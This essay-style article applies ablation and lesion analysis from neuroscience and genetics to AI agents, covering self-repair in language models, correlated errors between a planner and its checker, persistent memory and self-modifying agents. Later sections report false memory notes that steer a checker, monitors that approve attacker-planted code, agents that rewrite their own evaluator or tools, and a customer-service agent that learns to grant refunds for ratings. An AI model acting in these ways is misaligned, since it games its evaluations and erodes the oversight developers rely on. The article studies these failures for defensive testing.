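According to a press report quoted on Slashdot, the machine-learning specialist Gaël Varoquaux objected that the 6502 is about as different from a brain as it could be. Jonas and Kording had argued in their paper that most of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has one type of transistor, no randomness and only parts that an experimenter can reach. But they accepted that a large mammal's brain is much more specialised than the processor, so a misleading result like the Donkey Kong transistor may be less common there. By the same reasoning, lesions may be more informative about a checker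 with one narrow job than about a language model that every module shares.

Other researchers accepted the criticism and asked what would count as success. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) argues that an account of a circuit should preserve how the circuit computes its output, as well as the output itself. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) suggests that tinnitus researchers should also test their methods on systems they fully understand.

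### Removing several parts at once

Removing one part at a time can miss parts that back each other up. Keinan and colleagues proposed multi-perturbation Shapley analysis in 2004 to address this. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* describes experiments that each disable a different set of parts and record how well the system still performs. The Shapley value then averages a part's effect over the different sets, as it did for upgraded modules.

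Suppose a system works perfectly as long as at least one of three parts is intact. Removing one or two of them has no effect, so only removing all three reveals that they matter. The Shapley value gives each part a third of the credit.

*Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?* recommends calculating these values separately for several tasks, so that each gene gets a list of scores instead of one label. Scoring the Donkey Kong transistor this way across enough games would show that it was useful in other games too.

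*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compares single and combined removals in a network of 19 neurons that plays Space Invaders. The network plays badly, averaging 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people. But it is small enough for researchers to trace why each removal has its effect.

When Fakhar and Hilgetag removed one neuron at a time, neuron 0 seemed unimportant. When they removed one connection at a time, removing the loop from neuron 0 back to itself did the most damage. Removing the whole neuron, with all 11 of its connections, therefore did less harm than removing that loop alone.

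Neuron 0 makes the agent do nothing. Input neuron −4 activates neuron 0, and the loop keeps its activity low.

| What the researchers removed | What happened to neuron 0 | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Input from neuron −4 | It stayed quiet | Little or none |
| Loop | It became overactive, so the agent did nothing too often | Large fall |
| Input and loop | It stayed quiet | The score recovered |

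Neuroscientists call it a paradoxical lesion effect when a second lesion undoes the harm from the first. They described it first in cats and later in humans. Something similar can happen in the email assistant. Removing the checker lets the planner delete mail, and then removing the planner's option to request deletion makes the mail safe again.

The Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 as the most important and gave the input from neuron −4 a negative value. This pointed Fakhar and Hilgetag to the right part of the network, but they still had to analyze pairs and look closely at the neurons' activity to find the mechanism. They stress that a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes and doesn't show what the part computes.

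They also call the results of single removals biased, which seems too strong for some purposes. If a developer wants to know whether the network can play without neuron 0, removing that neuron correctly shows that it can. The Shapley value instead measures how much the neuron adds on average across many damaged versions of the network, most of which nobody would use.

Agreement between methods was not a reliable check either. The parts that mattered most when removed one at a time also tended to cause the largest changes in activity across the network, but the Shapley values were not related to these changes. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, including Kording, later examined this problem more generally in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024) and found that activity can be a poor guide to what a part contributes.

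### Yeast with two damaged genes

More than 80% of the genes in baker's yeast are non-essential, according to *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models*, meaning the yeast can survive the loss of any one of them. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, so fewer than 1,200 are essential on their own. A cell can often survive losing a useful gene because it has another way to do the same job.

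Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, looked for such backups by testing most possible pairs of genes. They made about 23 million double mutants, strains with changes to two genes. A strain cannot live without an essential gene, so for most essential genes they used versions that worked only partly at the test temperature.

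They then compared each double mutant's growth with the growth expected from the two single mutants. Geneticists usually calculate the expected rate by multiplying the single mutants' growth rates. If one mutant grows at 0.9 of the normal rate and the other at 0.8, the expected rate for the double mutant is 0.72. Slower growth than expected, such as 0.5, is a negative interaction, and faster growth, such as 0.8, is a positive one. In the most extreme negative interaction, synthetic lethality, neither mutation kills the cell alone but the two together do. The email assistant's two identical checkers are a similar pair.

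Costanzo and colleagues found about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones. The negative interactions include pairs in which one mutation already slows growth, and many pairs that grow more slowly than expected but survive, so 550,000 is not the number of pairs that do harm only together.

Only about 2.4% of the double mutants showed negative interactions, so a small random sample of pairs would miss nearly all of them. But these interactions tend to connect genes with related functions, and essential genes have about five times as many interactions as other genes. A developer with limited time might likewise start with modules that do related jobs, such as two checks on the same action, or modules that matter a great deal on their own.

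Knocking out genes in pairs also revealed more about their function than single knockouts could. Genes that work together tend to interact with the same genes, so Costanzo and colleagues could group genes by comparing their interactions.

Testing pairs misses harm that occurs only when three genes or modules are changed together. Six thousand genes form about 36 billion triples, more than 1,500 times the number of double mutants in the study. An agent with 20 modules has only 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, but a module can go wrong in many ways, whereas deleting a gene is one standard change. With ten faulty versions of each module, there are 19,000 pairs of faults and 1.14 million triples.

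### Language models that compensate for missing parts

A language model usually processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a block of artificial neurons. The layers add their outputs to a running total, which the model uses to calculate a score, called a logit, for every possible next word.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. When they disabled a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Another attention layer contributed more than before, and some late blocks of neurons that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less.

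This self-repair occurred even though the model's developers had not used dropout, one suspected cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network learns to work without them. McGrath and colleagues warned against treating a part as unimportant just because removing it has little effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single attention heads on ordinary text and found that models from several families partly compensated for the loss, which is called self-repair. The amount of repair varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model predicted the next word better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from a final step that rescales the sum of the contributions from all parts of the model. Disabling a head tends to make this sum smaller, so the rescaling gives the remaining contributions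 more weight. This part of the repair does not require any other head or neuron to change what it does.

### Finding a dormant backup

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads normally help it do this. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three changes the correct name's original lead of 2.57 over the other name by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

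Gong and colleagues prove that testing one part at a time in an intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from a part that does nothing. They therefore measure each attention head's effect twice, once with the three main heads present and once with them removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. For the 141 other heads, this takes 284 measurements, far fewer than testing every combination.

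The ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method Gong and colleagues tried that used only the intact model. Its accuracy depended on which heads they removed. When they removed other groups of three that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) also found, in an image-processing model, that compensation depended on what the missing part computed and not just on the size of the disturbance.

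Some functions have no backup that researchers can find. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched four models for a second set of connections that could handle the concept of animacy after the main set was removed. It found almost nothing, although the search could have missed a backup spread thinly across a model.

### Why self-repair happens

"Self-repair" suggests that a model detects damage and responds to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts simply keep doing what they always do. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the model's total effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal from those neurons and measured how much each of 81 later parts supported the verdict. Most of the later parts followed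 a straight line:

E = own + γλ

Here E is the part's support for the verdict, and λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 normally, 0 when it carries no information about the verdict and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is the part's support when λ is 0, and γ is how strongly the part responds to the signal. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. Normally the part's support is 1 − 3 = −2, so it works against the verdict. Removing the signal raises its support to 1, and reversing the signal raises it to 4. The part appears to compensate for the change in the signal, but its rule stays the same, just as the email assistant's checker keeps its rule when a developer replaces the planner.

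Of the 81 parts, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those had a negative γ. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the results at two others fairly well.

Parts often oppose each other even when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, layers tend to reverse part of what the previous layer added. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, yet it has the best-documented backups, so opposition between neighbouring layers cannot fully explain self-repair.

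Ahmad and colleagues believe their rule provides a single explanation, whereas Rushing and Nanda thought one was unlikely to exist. The evidence does not settle the matter. When Ahmad and colleagues tried the task with Mary and John on GPT-2 small, only seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule. They also attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to rescaling, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two studies used different tasks and disabled different parts.

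### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues reported in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (November 2026) that self-repair weakens as models grow. They studied sentences like the one about Mary and John in six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they removed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up for all of this loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, made up for only about a quarter.

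One reason is that the small model has more suppression that can be removed. Some heads normally lower the score of whichever name the model is about to give, and they lower it less when it is already low. These heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the smallest model, compared with 0.2 in the largest.

In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues removed a larger contribution and prevented some of the remaining heads from responding. The table gives the sizes in logits, and a negative loss means the correct name's lead grew.

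| | 410 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Loss when every other part could respond | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Loss when the main backup heads could not respond | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Loss when the backup and suppressing heads could not respond | 0.73 | 1.02 |

The largest model still has useful backups, since its loss rises from 0.58 to 0.88 when they cannot respond. Gupta and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that other heads may change in the opposite direction and cancel much of the backups' benefit.

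All these results come from one kind of sentence, and even the largest of these models is small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in the models that run today's agents. Still, the trend is a reason not to assume that a part is safe to remove from a large model because a smaller one worked without it.

### Removal tests on an agent

If a developer removes the email assistant's memory and sees no change over 500 test messages, the result does not show that the memory has no influence. The memory may be unnecessary, another module may have supplied the same facts, or none of the messages may have required them.

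Gong and colleagues' approach can be used to look for a backup to the memory with few tests. The developer leaves the memory out, removes each of the other modules in turn, and checks whether any of them matters more than it did with the memory in place. An agent with 20 modules needs 19 further tests. This would reveal a single backup but could miss a pair, because either one could compensate for the loss of the other.

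If removing the memory spoils one kind of reply, those replies depend on the memory in these tests. To find out what the memory contributes, the developer would have to change particular facts in it and predict which replies should change. The date tool would have looked like a meeting module in the original tests, but not in a test with an invoice.

Removing a module also cannot show what it could do under an attacker's control. Without its planner, the email assistant requests and deletes nothing, so a removal test would show a loss of usefulness but no harm.

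## Does the map hold when modules share a model or learn?

A developer who combines measurements of each module's influence, such as the results of removal tests, may wrongly assume that the modules fail independently, although they run on the same language model. Each measurement also describes the agent only as it was when tested. It can go out of date because memory carries the effects of one session into later ones and some agents rewrite their own parts.

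### When the planner and the checker fail together

Suppose the email assistant's planner wrongly asks to delete 10% of the messages the user needs, and its checker would wrongly approve deleting 10% of them. If these errors are independent, the assistant deletes 1% of the needed messages. If the checker errs on 60% of the messages the planner gets wrong, the assistant deletes 6%. Each module's error rate is 10% in both cases, so testing the modules separately would not reveal the difference.

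Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

joint error rate = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two error rates and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. With both error rates at 10%, the joint rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so the 6% case has a correlation of about 0.56.

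Language models do tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to one set of multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set (33% by chance) and 42% of the time in the second (13% by chance). Unlike the 60% in the email example, this 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often one model errs when the other does.

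Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when the models came from different companies. When they used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models because the grading model shared some of their mistakes. A checker that shares the planner's mistakes would likewise approve them.

Some of the overlap would remain even if the modules used different models, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose one message in ten is hard, and each module errs on 55% of the hard messages and 5% of the others. Each module errs on 10% of messages overall, but two modules err together on 3.25%, even with no other connection between them. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three observers judged a teammate in the card game Hanabi. Differences in how hard the teammates were to judge were enough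 to predict joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as if the errors were independent.

### What a different model adds

The usual remedy is to run the checker on a different model from the planner. The most direct support for this is *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37 models on nine benchmarks. It measured a checker's benefit as the share of accepted answers that were correct, minus the share of all answers that were correct. The benefit was largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own.

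Models can also be lenient towards work they have just produced. In one test in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), a monitor was five times more likely to approve a code change that followed an attacker's hidden instruction if it had just produced the change itself.

Gorbett and colleagues found a much smaller advantage from mixing model families. They had pairs of models, drawn from a set of 15, judge the same claims, and used a small classifier called a probe to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

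By the formula, if the email assistant's planner and checker each err on 10% of messages and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they err together on 4.2% of messages. An equally accurate checker from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, would reduce this to 3.3%. But if the new checker erred on 15% of messages, the joint rate would be 4.3%, and the developer would have paid for a second model without reducing joint errors.

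A small experiment by Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, shows how hard it is to tell whether a second model helps because it is different or because it is more capable. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by a model. One review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest of the other models, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from mixing models. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original.

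Developers can also choose models by how differently they write, not just by which company made them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated this difference for 38 models by measuring how well a file-compression program could shorten two models' responses together. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. This gain is useful, but the models' errors were still far from independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that voting among versions of a program written by different models achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent errors would allow, compared with less than 30% for versions written by one model.

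Giving the checker different information may matter more than giving it a different model. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes a simulation in which two of three reviewers had to approve an action. When the reviewers shared a faulty observation, the failure rate on unsafe tasks rose from 0.4% to 99.6%. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a checker on the same model can still catch errors if it looks up a source or repeats a calculation. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs already contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

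A checker made of fixed rules avoids the planner's misreadings altogether, but it can enforce only conditions that someone has managed to write down.

Developers have to measure the joint error rate whichever checker they choose. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) warns that a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and poor at catching those its own planner makes, so injected errors are not a substitute for real ones. Estimating the 60% in the email example to within about 10 percentage points would take 100 of the planner's own errors, which means labeling about 1,000 messages if the planner's error rate is 10%.

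### Effects that outlast a session

A range of influence measured over one task leaves out whatever the module stores for later. In an agent with memory, two rules apply in each session t:

b<sub>t</sub> = f(m<sub>1</sub>, …, m<sub>n</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t</sub>)

s<sub>t+1</sub> = g(m<sub>1</sub>, …, m<sub>n</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t</sub>)

Here s<sub>t</sub> is what the memory holds when the session starts. The first rule gives the agent's behaviour and the second gives the memory it passes on. A test that clears the memory before every task measures only the first rule.

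Suppose the email assistant handles each message in a separate session, and the checker can't see the planner's notes in the shared log until the next session. If the planner writes a false note that the user agreed to delete a sender's mail, the checker sees it too late for the first message, so the planner can reach three acts for that message and all four for every later message from that sender.

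Over n messages from that sender, the planner can produce 3<sup>n</sup> sequences of acts if the developer clears the notes each time, and 3 × 4<sup>n−1</sup> if the notes remain. The table also gives the worst total harm, counting 5 for each unauthorised reply and 10 for each deletion of a needed message.

| Messages | Sequences, notes cleared | Sequences, notes kept | Worst harm, notes cleared | Worst harm, notes kept |
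|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 786,432 | 50 | 95 |

The effect of memory is clearest in the harm per message, which stays at 5 when the notes are cleared and approaches 10 when they are kept. Testing single messages would give 5 in both cases.

Replacing the planner does not undo this. If an attacker controlled the planner for one session, the false note would remain after the developer restored the original planner. The next time that planner mistakenly asked to delete something from that sender, the checker would approve the request. The stored instruction that later led an agent to disclose banking records had a similar delayed effect.

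Harm can also build up in memory without an attacker. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at a medical practice that keeps notes on one diabetic patient and later copies them into a reply to another.

To measure such effects, they saved copies of the memory after increasing numbers of interactions and asked the agent the same questions with each copy. They counted an unsafe answer only if it drew on the memory and the same model answered safely without it. Counting violations over time would not have been enough. When they ran an agent through 1,867 emails from the energy company Enron, violations increased with or without memory as the company approached collapse and its emails grew more sensitive.

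The rate of such answers tended to rise as the memory grew, across eight memory designs and in agents like OpenClaw. Many of the questions had already caused a violation in a pilot test, so the rates overstate the risk in ordinary use, but randomly chosen questions showed the same trend at lower rates. A developer could measure a module's range the same way, by testing it with the memory as it stands after 0, 100 and 1,000 messages.

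### Limits on what memory may hold

The hazard analysis's rule that only the user can create a record of permission would also stop the false note, but the user would have to answer more questions.

Developers can also limit the kinds of information an agent remembers. Some agents store both records of past tasks and rules they have inferred from them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that deleting a bad rule may not get rid of it, because the agent may infer it again from records of what it did under that rule. Their evidence for this loop is only correlational.

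They tested this remedy in four comparisons, and making the agent discard each rule after use raised its success rate by 3.3 to 28 percentage points. Across nine settings, their full method completed 59.9% of tasks, compared with 53.5% for an agent that kept only records, and it needed the fewest model calls. This limit on memory therefore did not reduce performance, though the tests did not measure safety.

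Another option is to inspect memories when the agent retrieves them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that does this before the agent answers, and it detected 97.0% and 98.4% of the violations in two tests. Those figures do not measure how many harmless memories it would block. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a more exact but slower check, which runs the agent with and without a memory and compares the next action and final outcome between the two runs.

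### Agents that change their own parts

Some agents change their own memory, workflow, tools or model weights to perform better. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested separately how each kind of change affects safety.

In the memory test, a coding agent stored strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. In the workflow test, software spent 20 rounds improving another coding agent's sequence of steps. The researchers asked each agent to write harmful code before and after these changes, then tried adding an instruction as a safeguard. The instruction told the first agent to treat its memories as references and the second to consider safety when combining answers.

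| Result (%) | Before | After the change | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory: attacks that succeeded | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow: attacks that succeeded | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

The improved workflow produced three answers and then combined them. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and a detailed answer to a harmful request can do more damage. A developer who inspected the new step without running it could easily have approved it, because the workflow looked harmless.

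Models that trained themselves on tasks they had generated also became less safe. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before it trained itself. In the tool tests, agents built a tool for one task and reused it in another, and on average they acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. When agents considered adopting public software with hidden malicious code, the most cautious model refused only 7.3% of it. An instruction to check for safety raised that to 69.0%. Unlike the figures in the table, the rates for tools do not compare the same agent before and after a change, so they show a weakness but cannot show that the change caused it.

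Safety fell gradually during self-training, but a change in memory could reduce it suddenly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it had begun to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

A larger study, *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, September 2026), compared personal assistants that could change their own instruction files, memory handling or tools with copies that could not. The self-changing assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the copies failed none, but the researchers had searched for tests that the copies would pass. Across all the tests tried during that search, the self-changing assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the copies failed 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer,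 although the tests still came from a search for failures.

In the 720 selected tests, the failure rate was 56% for assistants that changed their tools, 39% for those that changed their instructions and 37% for those that changed their memory. One assistant rewrote a tool so that the tool hid private details only on request. The changes also raised the share of tasks completed from 36% to 47%. Each assistant could change only one kind of part, so the study could not detect harm that arises only when changes to different parts combine. Zhang and colleagues found such harm with pairs of safe updates.

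### Measuring again after a change

An agent that changes itself has to be measured again, which takes many runs. Testing all 16 combinations of old and new versions of four modules on 250 tasks takes 4,000 runs, so repeating the test after each of 100 updates would take 400,000. Changing one module at a time would reduce that to 125,000 but would miss interactions between modules. A developer can reduce the number of runs further by retesting only the modules that a change is likely to affect, or by testing less often. But in the customer-service simulation, testing every 50 rounds would have found the problem 40 rounds late.

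Testing each update before the agent adopts it avoids that delay, but the test's guarantees are limited. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that no automatic procedure can accept every improvement and reject every other update for all possible agents. Such a procedure is possible if there are finitely many proposed updates and it judges each over a bounded run. But its guarantee then doesn't cover harm that appears after the run ends, such as the effect of a note that the checker reads a month later.

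The agent must also be unable to change the test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that if an agent changes its own evaluator, its scores may rise only because the test got easier. It suggests running the old and new evaluators on the same saved candidates. For the email assistant, a developer could give the old and new checkers the same 1,000 saved requests and examine every request where they disagree.

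Monitoring can catch some failures between tests. Das and colleagues trained a monitor to read the reasoning that Kimi K2.5 wrote before acting. The monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe runs. It caught about 90% of the harm from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of the harm from changed tools. This is because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

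If a bad update gets through, the developer has to reverse it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) cites a survey that found the evidence weakest for this kind of repair, trying to remove what later versions have inherited. Keeping a copy of each earlier version helps only if the copy includes the memory and tools. Otherwise, the restored planner will keep using the notes and tools that the faulty version left behind.
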